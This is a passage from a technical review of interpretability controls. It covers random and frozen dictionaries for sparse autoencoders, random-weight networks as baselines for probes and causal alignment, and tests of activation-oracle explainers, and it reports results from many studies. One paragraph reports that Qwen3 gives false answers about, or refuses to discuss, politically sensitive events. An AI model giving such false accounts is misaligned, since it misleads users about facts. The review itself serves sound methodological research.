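The causal editing test replaces some of the feature strengths for one word with those for another. For instance, an edit to "Paris" using values from "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would therefore score about 0.5.

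The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active vectors at layer 12 of Gemma, with standard deviations over three training runs.

| Score | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.475 ± 0.004 |
| Sparse probing | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.638 ± 0.013 |
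| Causal editing | 0.720 ± 0.049 | 0.728 ± 0.038 | 0.554 ± 0.028 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The paper's headline comparisons combine different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every metric. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.79 against the trained SAE's 0.85 on explained variance, 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing, and 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability (the main text gives 0.88). The sparse probing result, 0.69 against 0.72, comes from the frozen decoder.

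The frozen decoder in the table isn't purely random either, because its vectors are drawn with the same covariance as real activations. Korznikov and colleagues also tried uniformly random directions, but used the covariance-matched vectors because they did better. Explained variance with the uniform directions was only 0.43.

### How close the scores really are

The gap in explained variance is small but far larger than the variation between runs. It looks larger when expressed as error. The soft-frozen SAE leaves 21.5% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14.8% for the trained SAE, so its error is 45% higher.

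The tie on causal editing is much less certain. With three runs each and standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05, the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.1 in either direction. The interpretability scores come from a single run with 200 features per SAE, so their variation between runs is unknown. Noise affects these benchmarks more widely, as Chanin also reports in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*

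Korznikov and colleagues tested whether trained SAEs scored significantly higher than each baseline, across both models and two kinds of SAE. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons. On causal editing, they did so in 20 of the 24 comparisons with baselines that had a fully frozen part, but in none of the 6 with the soft-frozen decoder baseline, whose vectors can still learn.

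Some of the near-ties on editing are also weak evidence about the dictionaries. At layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the baselines scored 0.49 to 0.51. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, so the trained SAEs had almost no success for a baseline to match. At layer 12, where the trained SAE succeeded, the frozen decoder's margin over 0.5 was only a quarter of the trained SAE's.

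On the other tests, it matters which part is random. Interpretability and sparse probing depend on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn useful patterns of activity, so good scores on these tests don't show that random features are interpretable. The frozen encoder is a better control for both. Only about 30% of its features had interpretability scores above 0.7. In sparse probing, its margin over guessing was 62% of the trained SAE's. That is still a lot for features that respond to random directions, but with 73,728 features, some will match a concept by chance.

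### How random a soft-frozen dictionary is

Let s be the random starting direction of a dictionary vector, and u any direction at right angles to it. The vector

d = 0.8s + 0.6u

has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with s, so a soft-frozen decoder can learn it. Its cosine with u is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size, so d is much closer to u than a random vector would be.

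Several such vectors together can represent u better than one can alone. If four of them start in unrelated directions but all lean towards u, their sum has a cosine of 0.83 with u, because their random parts partly cancel.

Korznikov and colleagues argue that a soft-frozen dictionary has practically no chance of containing a given true feature. They calculate that the probability of the feature lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match. A dictionary direction could reach a cosine of 0.8 with the feature only if it started with a cosine of at least 0.28, which is also extremely unlikely. But the argument doesn't rule out a cosine of 0.6, and six of the eight ordinary SAEs on SynthSAEBench averaged less than that.

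A further experiment varied the limit. The table adds the frozen decoder with uniformly random directions, which corresponds to a limit of 1.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Largest possible cosine with u | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
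| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise that probing and editing scores change little as the limit rises from 0.80 to 0.95, but the comparison with the frozen decoder is more revealing. Letting the vectors move just far enough to reach a cosine of 0.31 with a new direction closes 62% of the gap in explained variance between frozen and trained SAEs, and 75% of the gap in causal editing. The small learned part evidently accounts for most of the trained SAEs' advantage on these two measures. Sparse probing doesn't improve, as expected of a test that uses only the encoder.

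Ordinary training may work similarly. After 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, although most of its dictionary vectors had barely changed direction. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training and take it as a sign that SAEs make efficient use of nearly random directions. But in 2,304 dimensions, a small change in direction can carry a lot of information.

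The soft-frozen results are thus weak evidence that random dictionaries match trained ones, and better evidence that these tests can't distinguish a clean feature direction from one that is still 64% random by squared length. The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, from February 2026, concluded that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The revised version concludes only that current metrics can't certify that features are meaningful, which fits the evidence better.

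### Dictionaries from separate training runs

If dictionary vectors correspond to features of the network, SAEs trained from different random starts should learn many of the same vectors. A common measure of this overlap is the highest cosine similarity between each vector in one dictionary and any vector in the other, averaged over the first dictionary. Two random dictionaries of M vectors in n dimensions score somewhat below √(2 ln M / n), so chance agreement is higher for larger dictionaries and lower-dimensional activations. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives a more precise value, within 0.03% of the measured score of random dictionaries.

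Liu used this as the baseline for SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between the dictionaries was still near chance. Agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. On the language model Pythia-410M, it reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. These ratios aren't comparable between models, because the maximum cosine is 1 and the highest possible ratio therefore depends on the chance level. In the arithmetic model, chance is about 0.30, so even identical dictionaries would have a ratio of about 3.3.

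*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes the same delay. When reconstruction seemed to have converged, the similarity between dictionaries was within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised this similarity, but agreement on when features are active and what they do rose more slowly. A dictionary that looks random may therefore need more training or a different design. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should report consistency between runs alongside reconstruction. An earlier version of their paper reports high consistency for TopK SAEs.

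Two features can point the same way but be active on different inputs, so comparing their effects is also useful. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature from a vision model's activations, separately removed its counterpart in another SAE, and compared the changes in the model's output. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of pairs had nearly the same effect. No pair did when the second SAE had a frozen random decoder, although these SAEs still explained 81.5% of the variance at one layer, compared with 89.5% for trained SAEs.

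Shuffling the pairs among trained features also gave 0%. Both controls were almost certain to score near 0%, since two features can hardly have the same effect if their vectors point in different directions. They show that the 12% to 70% isn't luck, but not that the shared features are meaningful.

### A graph score that fell after masking

SAEs can also share information that doesn't show up in any single pair of features. An attribution graph estimates how changing one feature's strength at one layer would affect each feature at the next. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on Pythia-70M from several random starts and tried to rebuild one SAE's graph from another's. Li approximated each vector in one SAE by a combination of a few vectors from the other, then used these combinations to translate the graph. The score is one minus the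 ratio of the squared error to the graph's total squared size, so an empty graph scores 0.

The translation scored 0.57 on the whole graph, compared with 0.22 when each feature could have only one counterpart. It scored higher than every shuffled translation and every random translation of the same sparsity. Only 20% of the dictionary vectors needed just one vector from the other SAE. The dictionaries evidently had much in common as groups of vectors, even where individual vectors differed.

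The score was 0.85 on the features active in the first SAE. But this translation could use all of the second SAE's features, including those inactive on the input, which an attribution graph normally leaves out. When Li masked the inactive features, the score fell to 0.47.

Most of the loss came from features that had just missed the cutoff for being active. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. The random translations couldn't have revealed this problem because they only test whether the mapping between the dictionaries contains information, which it does. The mask tests whether that information is in the graph a researcher would see.

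### Matching symbols with trained and random features

Trained features have a clear advantage in matching items across notations, such as the same theorem in the proof languages Lean and Metamath. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) study this task in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*. Their method describes each item by the average strengths of its SAE features, gives rare features more weight, and picks the most similar item in the other notation.

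The baseline replaces the SAE's encoder with a random one that has the same 131,072 features, the same rarity weighting and nearly the same average number of active features per token (123 against 128). The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for Gemma-2-9B. This score is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

| Task | Raw activations | Random features | Trained SAE |
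|---|---|---|---|
| Lean to Isabelle | 0.912 | 0.865 | 0.961 |
| Lean to Metamath | 0.210 | 0.146 | 0.661 |
| Lean to HOL Light | 0.539 | 0.349 | 0.898 |
| YAGO to Wikidata (knowledge graphs) | 0.860 | 0.797 | 0.962 |
| Arabic to English terms | 0.595 | 0.425 | 0.722 |
| Programs in seven languages | 0.454 | 0.417 | 0.464 |

Yang and colleagues wrote down their criterion before running this control. They would keep their claim about learned features if the trained SAE was significantly ahead on at least 12 of 16 comparisons. It was ahead on 16 of the 17 they eventually tested.

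The sparsity of the trained and random features matched only on average. The median number of active random features was 50, and 11% of the random features were never active in the sample used to set the threshold. This unevenness seems unlikely to explain the trained features' lead of more than 0.5 with the rarity weighting. Without the weighting, however, the trained features scored 0.095 on Metamath, below the random features' 0.156.

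These results are compatible with those of Korznikov and colleagues. The matching method uses only the encoder, which Yang and colleagues randomised. SAEs with a frozen encoder also did significantly worse than trained ones in 11 of 12 sparse-probing comparisons. An SAE with a trained encoder and a random dictionary might match symbols well.

Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the frozen-decoder baseline on vectors that summarise satellite images. On one of their two datasets, trained SAEs left an eighth as much variance unexplained as the frozen version. But the frozen version scored as well on specificity, measured by how many of 20 groups of concepts, such as water or cropland, each feature aligned with. Of the trained features, 88% aligned with at most one group, while the median coordinate of the original vectors aligned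 with 12. Most of the trained features aligned with none, so a feature can score well on this measure without representing any known concept. Benson and colleagues attribute the specificity to sparsity and only the accurate reconstruction to the learned dictionary.

### Claims that a random dictionary can refute

If a score is just as high in a control with random dictionary vectors, it can't be evidence for the learned ones. The control has to randomise the part that the claim is about, so a frozen random decoder can't refute a claim about when features are active.

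When an SAE with frozen parts scores as well as a fully trained one, the trained SAE may still have found real features, because the test may be unable to detect them. Korznikov and colleagues overlook this when they suggest that TopK's success on artificial data, where it recovered the most features, was an artefact of that data. Their evidence is that TopK SAEs with frozen parts remained competitive with fully trained ones on Gemma.

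A trained SAE that beats a random dictionary hasn't necessarily found real features. Giving random vectors the covariance of real activations raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57 without identifying any features. A random dictionary can also be too weak a baseline. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026), SAE directions from all 15 dictionaries altered the model's output more effectively than random directions of the same size. Directions from only two of the dictionaries did better than the difference between two average activations, which requires no SAE.

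Comparing particular features with random ones from the same trained SAE can be a harder test of whether those features matter. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* applies this test to a network that forecasts the volatility implied by option prices. The usual analysis identified five families of concepts that recurred across training runs. Only one affected the forecasts more than randomly chosen features did, although probes could decode several of the others from the SAE.

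All of these controls leave the network's weights unchanged, so they can't show whether a score depends on anything the network learned. Testing this requires training SAEs on a network with random weights, as Heap and colleagues did in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2026).

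## Run the same method on a network with random weights

An untrained network has random weights and makes useless predictions, but it still looks up a vector for each token and passes it through its layers. A researcher can run an interpretability method on this network with the same texts, architecture and settings used for the trained one. If the score stays the same, it doesn't depend on anything the trained network learned.

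The researcher has to retrain the tool on the random network. An SAE or probe fitted to the original activations would fail on the new ones simply because they are different vectors, so almost any result would pass the control.

Beating shuffled data is often much easier than beating a random network. *PhysSAE* (2026) studies networks trained to solve physics equations and looks inside them for quantities that vary smoothly over space and time. Shuffling a quantity across positions destroys its smoothness, so every quantity passed the shuffle test by more than five standard deviations. But networks with random weights also compute smooth functions, so *PhysSAE* requires a score above the 95th percentile of a set of comparison networks, five of them untrained and the rest trained on other equations.

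### What each kind of randomisation keeps

Random networks differ in how much of the original they preserve. The embeddings in the table are the vectors a network looks up before its first layer.

| What changes | What stays | Where a lasting score could come from |
|---|---|---|
| All weights return to their values before training | The architecture | The text and the architecture |
| New random weights match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix | Also the overall size of the trained weights | Also the scale of the activations |
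| The same, except that the embeddings stay trained | Also what the network learned about single tokens | Also the learned embeddings |
| The trained weights within a layer swap places | The exact set of values, including extreme ones | Also a few unusually large weights |
| Only some layers get random weights | Everything learned in the other layers | The layers that stay trained |
| The network trains on shuffled labels | The training process and the inputs | Anything that training produces without a real pattern to learn |

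Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used the first three methods. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists redrawing and shuffling the weights as two ways to run the same test, but the two can give different results. Weights redrawn from a bell curve with the right variance almost never include the extreme values that a trained layer may contain, while shuffling keeps all of them.

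Resetting only some layers helps locate the source of a result. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) does this with TabPFN-3, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. In the trained network, the activations spread over more dimensions in the earlier layers and fewer in the later ones. This pattern disappeared when the whole network had random weights, and also when only the 24 main blocks did. It therefore depends on what those blocks learned, and the trained embeddings can't produce it alone.

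*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests a control that takes less compute, which is to multiply every activation by the same random rotation Q. The rotation doesn't change how well a linear probe can do, because (Qw)·(Qx) = w·x. It also preserves lengths, angles and the best possible FVE, so it is useful only for testing claims about individual coordinates.

### Saliency maps and sentence encoders

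The control became well known through saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output, and recomputed the maps at each step. Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, gave nearly the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Their maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

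Two further methods gave mixed results. They multiply a pixel's value by a measure of the network's sensitivity to it, so a pixel with value zero gets zero importance whatever the weights are. In one example, a bird remained visible in the maps after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the maps' values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the classification, stopped correlating with the original signs almost immediately, a change that someone looking at the maps would have missed.

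A failure can also come from the test images. If an image contains a single object, a map that highlights the object looks right for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label, and Guided Backpropagation passes. A pass can also be misleading. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make a network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, which could change a map by itself. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tests a weather model, also compares five random networks with each other to measure how much their maps normally vary. These maps were always more similar to one another than to the trained network's.

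Around the same time, language researchers found that random networks were strong baselines. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\*, vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) probed untrained encoders, along with other networks, for grammatical properties of sentences. They describe the untrained encoders as random projections of pretrained word vectors. Even a plain average of word vectors did well at naming the tense of the main verb. In 95% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense among all the verbs, so the probe could succeed without identifying the main verb.

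In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) compared random encoders with two trained ones on ten tasks. On average, the best random encoder scored only 1.7 points below InferSent, which was trained on a large labelled dataset, and 0.4 points above SkipThought, which took about a month to train but used older word vectors.

Their results also show why the random network needs as many activations as the trained one. On a task that sorts questions by type, averaged word vectors with 300 numbers scored 81.5%, and InferSent, with 4,096 numbers, scored 90.8%. Multiplying the word vectors by a random matrix to give 4,096 numbers raised their score to 88.8%, because the classifier had more features to use. InferSent's training therefore accounts for only 2 points of its 9.3-point lead over the original word vectors.

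### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap and colleagues first posted their study in 2025, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained SAEs on five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each. Each SAE had 32 active vectors and a dictionary 64 times the activation dimension, and was trained on 100 million tokens. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred.

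They scored the interpretability of 100 features from each SAE with a test similar to that of Korznikov and colleagues. Here Llama 3.1 70B judged from a feature's description whether the feature was active at tokens marked in a text. The score is an AUROC.

The random networks' features scored nearly as well as the trained networks' features across model sizes and layers, while the noise control stayed around chance. Explained variance and cosine similarity showed broadly the same pattern. Random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained network's than the true starting weights did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect the size of the weights is responsible. This is a good reason to match weight size, since a difference in size alone could otherwise look like an effect of learning.

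The SAEs for the trained and random networks may reach similar reconstruction scores in different ways. Delisle and Tan found that most of the variance in the trained Pythia-160M comes from a few enormous values. A random network probably has no such values, so its SAE has to explain variance in the rest of the activation. Loss recovered can't be compared between the two networks, because a random network's loss is very high with or without the SAE.

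The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, Heap and colleagues trained small SAEs, with 4 active vectors and a dictionary only twice the activation dimension. These SAEs had clearly worse explained variance and loss recovered than the full-sized ones, but similar interpretability scores.

### Measures that separated trained from random networks

Heap and colleagues suspected that the random networks' features were simpler, so they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If a share pₜ of the activity falls on token t, the entropy is

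entropy = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Entropy is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and rises as the feature responds to more tokens. It increased with depth in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, so even the features in their late layers mostly detected particular tokens.

Heap and colleagues published randomly chosen example features from Pythia-6.9B. The table averages ten features from each network, taken from layers 0 to 16. These samples are too small for precise estimates, but they illustrate the pattern.

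| Network | Interpretability score | Entropy, layers 0 to 8 | Entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Trained, with noise as input | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

One feature from layer 16 of the trained network was active on house numbers in European addresses. It scored 0.957, although its description mentions only reference numbers in formal documents. A feature from the same layer of the random network was active almost exclusively on the word "record" and scored 0.969. The trained network's feature depends on context, yet it scored slightly lower than one that a keyword search could replace.

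A description can score well even when it names the wrong token. Another feature of the random network was active on the end of words such as "haunted" and "undaunted". Its description refers to the letters "ol" at the end of words but still scored 0.926, presumably because mentioning word endings was enough to pick out the right marks.

Entropy alone would be a poor measure of quality, since the noise control had the highest entropy. It is more informative when combined with the interpretability score. In the random networks, features active on many tokens tended to have poor descriptions. The trained network also had features that were active on many tokens but had accurate descriptions. Averaging over all features hides this group, which contains the best candidates for learned concepts.

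*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates trained from random networks by measuring how strongly each feature at the input of a computation affects each feature at its output. In trained networks, these effects were always concentrated in substantially fewer pairs of features than in networks with random weights. This was true even for ordinary SAEs, and the difference was larger for SAEs trained to make the effects sparse.

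Individual features can also disappear while the average stays above chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in activation coordinates, without an SAE.

| Model | Trained score | Random score | Random features above the 0.75 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

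Chance is 0.5, so the random networks kept 36% to 52% of the trained networks' margin over chance. The paper attributes this remaining margin to similarities between token embeddings that persist through the random layers. This result would considerably weaken a claim based on the average score, but the claim that training creates these features remains well supported in Qwen and Gemma.

### Why random networks have sparse features

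Heap and colleagues propose two explanations. One is that the input already has a sparse structure and the random layers preserve it. Suppose that an activation x is a sum of a few vectors from a dictionary D, with strengths z, so that x = Dz. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W outputs

Wx = (WD)z

The strengths are unchanged and only the dictionary is different, so an SAE can find the same features after the layer as before it. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in a toy example, a small random network with a nonlinear step also preserved much of the structure.

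The other explanation is that random layers create sparse structure themselves. To test it, Heap and colleagues made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. SAEs reconstructed these data much better than Gaussian noise at the same level of sparsity. Most of that gap disappeared after both datasets passed through a random two-layer network. SAEs also reconstructed both real word vectors and matching Gaussian noise more efficiently after a random network had processed them.

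Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. The low entropy of the random networks' features favours the first. Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionary for the largest model has 262,144 vectors, or about five per token. As long as each token always has the same embedding, even a random one, the SAE can learn to detect tokens. The noise control removes this consistency, and the interpretability scores fall to chance. (This doesn't rule out the second explanation, because sparse structure in pure noise would have no sensible description in words.)

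The ICLR version therefore makes a narrower claim than the 2025 version, which suggested that SAEs offer limited insight into what a network has learned to compute. It now says that high average scores are not enough to show learned computation, and that SAEs may still capture information found only in trained networks. The experiments support this narrower claim. They cover only one family of models, and the entropy results point to a difference that the average scores miss.

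### Probes on a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* begins by running 300 film reviews through a BERT language model whose weights are all random, and looking for correlations between the reviews' sentiment and the main directions of variation at each layer. Several correlations were nominally significant, but they probably would not be after a correction for the number of tests. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance. This result is harder to dismiss, because the words of a review do give clues about its sentiment.

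The appendix compares three kinds of probe with guessing and then with 100 random networks.

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, BERT | Large advantage at every layer | No significant advantage at any layer |
| Part of speech, BERT | Large advantage | Much smaller, and significant only in the middle layers |
| Location of places, Pythia-160M | About 100 standard deviations, at the embeddings | About 25 standard deviations, in the final layers |

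The sentiment result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Each probe had about 900 training sentences for 768 coordinates, so overfitting could have hidden a real advantage. The gap also widened in the later layers.

In the location task, the random networks kept Pythia's trained embeddings, so this baseline includes what Pythia learned about single tokens. A probe on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, close to what Barenholtz got from static word vectors. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered the R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did somewhat better.

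An advantage of 25 standard deviations can be a small gain in R², because the unit is the variation between random networks, which may be tiny. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.004, a gain of only 0.1 would equal 25 standard deviations. The gain in R² is a better measure of how much the layers contributed.

### Flexible causal alignments

Probes show only what can be decoded, so some researchers test causal claims instead. They propose an algorithm that the network might be using, and check whether changing one step inside the network has the same effect as changing it in the algorithm. Suppose the task is to decide whether the objects match in both of two pairs or in neither. The proposed algorithm first records whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair does, and compares the two results.

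To test this, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search. It works roughly as follows:

1. Apply a reversible map to the activations, and reserve some of the resulting coordinates for "the left pair is equal".
2. Run the network on two inputs, one with an equal left pair and one with an unequal left pair.
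3. Copy the reserved coordinates from the second run into the first, reverse the map, and let the network continue.
4. Check whether the network gives the answer that the algorithm gives after the same swap.
5. Adjust the map by gradient descent until this happens as often as possible, then test it on new inputs.

The final accuracy is a reconstruction score in which the algorithm replaces the network. The original method allows only linear maps, which can rotate the activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues tried more flexible, nonlinear maps in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). On the matching task, where guessing gives about 50% accuracy, their most flexible map reached over 80% on a small network with random weights.

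They also tested Pythia models on the indirect object identification task, with an algorithm that uses the order of the names to choose the right one. Nonlinear maps reached 100% on random networks of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect results from the start of training. With linear maps, only the fully trained model came close to 100%.

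A random network isn't carrying out the algorithm, so the result must come from the map. The activation still contains the names and their order, which the map can extract. The map's inverse can then write a vector that makes the remaining random layers output the right name. Memorising the training examples can't explain the result, because the maps also worked on new sentences.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network under certain conditions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has, for each possible output, an activation that produces it. The proof also assumes that the network solves the task. The random networks did not, so the experiments go beyond the cases the theorem covers. The theorem doesn't guarantee, however, that anyone can find the map from limited data.

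Allowing only linear maps avoids the problem in these experiments, but it assumes that the network stores the information linearly. Researchers can check a more flexible map by also fitting it to random networks. If a map of a given size fits the trained network but not the random ones, its success depends on something the network learned. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient as training progressed, so their results show such a difference, although it doesn't appear with the largest maps.

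### Random networks contain real information

A good score on a random network may not be an error. The words of a text largely determine its topic, sentiment and parts of speech, and random layers preserve most of that information. Sutter and colleagues show that, with exact arithmetic, a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces different activations for different inputs. A probe that finds nouns in a random network may therefore describe the activations correctly.

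The claim being tested determines what a random-network control can refute. If a researcher claims only that a property is decodable, or wants a detector that works, a high score on a random network is not a problem, though the researcher should still check whether a classifier on the text alone does as well. But if the claim is that training created a representation or that the network computes the property, only the trained network's advantage over random networks supports it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for parts of speech, and warns against concluding that layers without a significant advantage lack part-of-speech information. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which uses language models to predict brain responses, also treats random networks as a baseline for how much training adds beyond the architecture, the tokens and the fitted predictor.

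The difference between the two scores can also understate what training did. Learning to predict text may involve discarding details that random layers keep, so a trained network could score lower on those details while representing others much better. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the two smallest Pythia models were harder to align after full training than before it. They suggest that activations pointed in similar directions late in training, which made it harder for the map to extract the relevant information.

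Subtracting the random network's score can hide information that the trained activations add, as can subtracting the word embeddings' score. Conditional probing with the random network's activations as the baseline avoids this.

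## Take the activation away from an explainer model

An explainer model may answer correctly by using its own knowledge or by text inversion, which is recovering the input text. To test for this, a researcher replaces the activation and repeats the question. The table lists five replacements, from the least to the most demanding comparison.

| What the explainer gets | Rival explanation that it tests |
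|---|---|
| The question alone | The explainer's general knowledge and the wording of the question are enough |
| A zero vector, a mean vector or noise | The explainer falls back on answers that were usually right in training |
| An activation from another input | The answer is so general that it suits many inputs |
| The input text and no activation | Anyone who read the text could have given the answer |
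| An activation from a different model that read the same text | The answer comes from the text and the explainer's own knowledge |

### Questions without activations

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) tested an activation oracle with and without activations. They studied Qwen3, a Chinese model that has information about politically sensitive events but often gives false answers about them or refuses to discuss them. On prompts about three such topics, the oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 cases with the activations and in 7 of 9 without them. Nine cases are too few to show that the activations did harm, but the 5 successes aren't evidence that the oracle got any information from the activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has the same information about the events, and the fine-tuning seems to have loosened the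 censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

Leaving the activation out changes the format of the prompt, which may confuse an explainer that always had an activation in training. A blank vector keeps the format but is harder to construct than it sounds. Anthropic's activation oracles take the vector h at a placeholder token and add the activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

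h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖

Rescaling a zero vector would mean dividing by zero, so the researcher has to skip the addition. Rescaling the mean activation makes it as strong as a real one, so the explainer may describe it as if it came from a real text. Noise doesn't resemble any particular text, but it is also unlike anything in the training data. Each input can distort the explainer's output in a different way, so the highest score among them is the safest baseline.

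*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tried several such controls. Its explainer consists of a trained adapter, which converts an activation into vectors that a language model can take as input in place of words, and the language model itself, which is fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, the language model did poorly without activations, especially on questions about specific facts, and adding outputs from a random adapter didn't help. After fine-tuning, it answered classification questions substantially better even without activations, but it remained much weaker than the full explainer on specific facts and summaries. The full explainer therefore uses the activations, but part of its classification score may only reflect what it learned about the usual answers.

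The question alone is also a useful baseline when a tool seems to have discovered something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented four case studies in which an NLA helped to explain a model's behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described each behaviour to two Claude models whose training data predate the NLA paper, and asked for the five most likely causes. In every case, the cause that the NLA had pointed to was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions may have contained hints, because their writers knew the causes. Still, the NLA was probably more useful for supporting these hypotheses than for suggesting them.

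The noise control has a precedent in research on brain recordings. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) examined systems that translate electrical signals from a reader's scalp into the text they are reading. They trained one copy of a system on real signals and another on random numbers, then tested each copy on both. The table gives the results for a system built on the language model BART. BLEU-1 is roughly the percentage of output words that also occur in the correct text.

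| Trained on | Tested on | BLEU-1, given the correct previous words | BLEU-1, on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Signals | 39.31 | 13.69 |
| Signals | Noise | 39.34 | 13.87 |
| Noise | Signals | 39.67 | 14.05 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.69 | 14.22 |

The system did as well on noise as on brain signals. Earlier evaluations had given it the correct previous words at every step, a practice called teacher forcing, which nearly tripled the score without any information from the signals. Without teacher forcing, the system often began with "He was" whatever the person was reading. T5, one of the other language models, scored about one point higher with signals than with noise. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) reports that several representative systems still depend on teacher forcing. An explainer model's validation loss has the same weakness, because the model sees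 the correct previous words while it predicts each new one.

### The same words in a different context

Many answers from activation oracles would fit almost as well if the activation came from another input. Jakkli and colleagues found that 49.4% of the answers they collected from 77 probes were vague or generic. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits most maths problems. Others were specific but wrong. When a model was working out how to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle described it as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

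Swapping in an activation from an unrelated text doesn't test for text inversion, because an oracle that had only recovered the text would also change its answer. Activation oracles are especially prone to text inversion because in about 600,000 of their roughly one million training examples, the task is to produce the words just before or after an activation. If a model has just written "modular arithmetic" and the oracle's output is that the model is uncertain about modular arithmetic, the oracle may only have recovered those two words.

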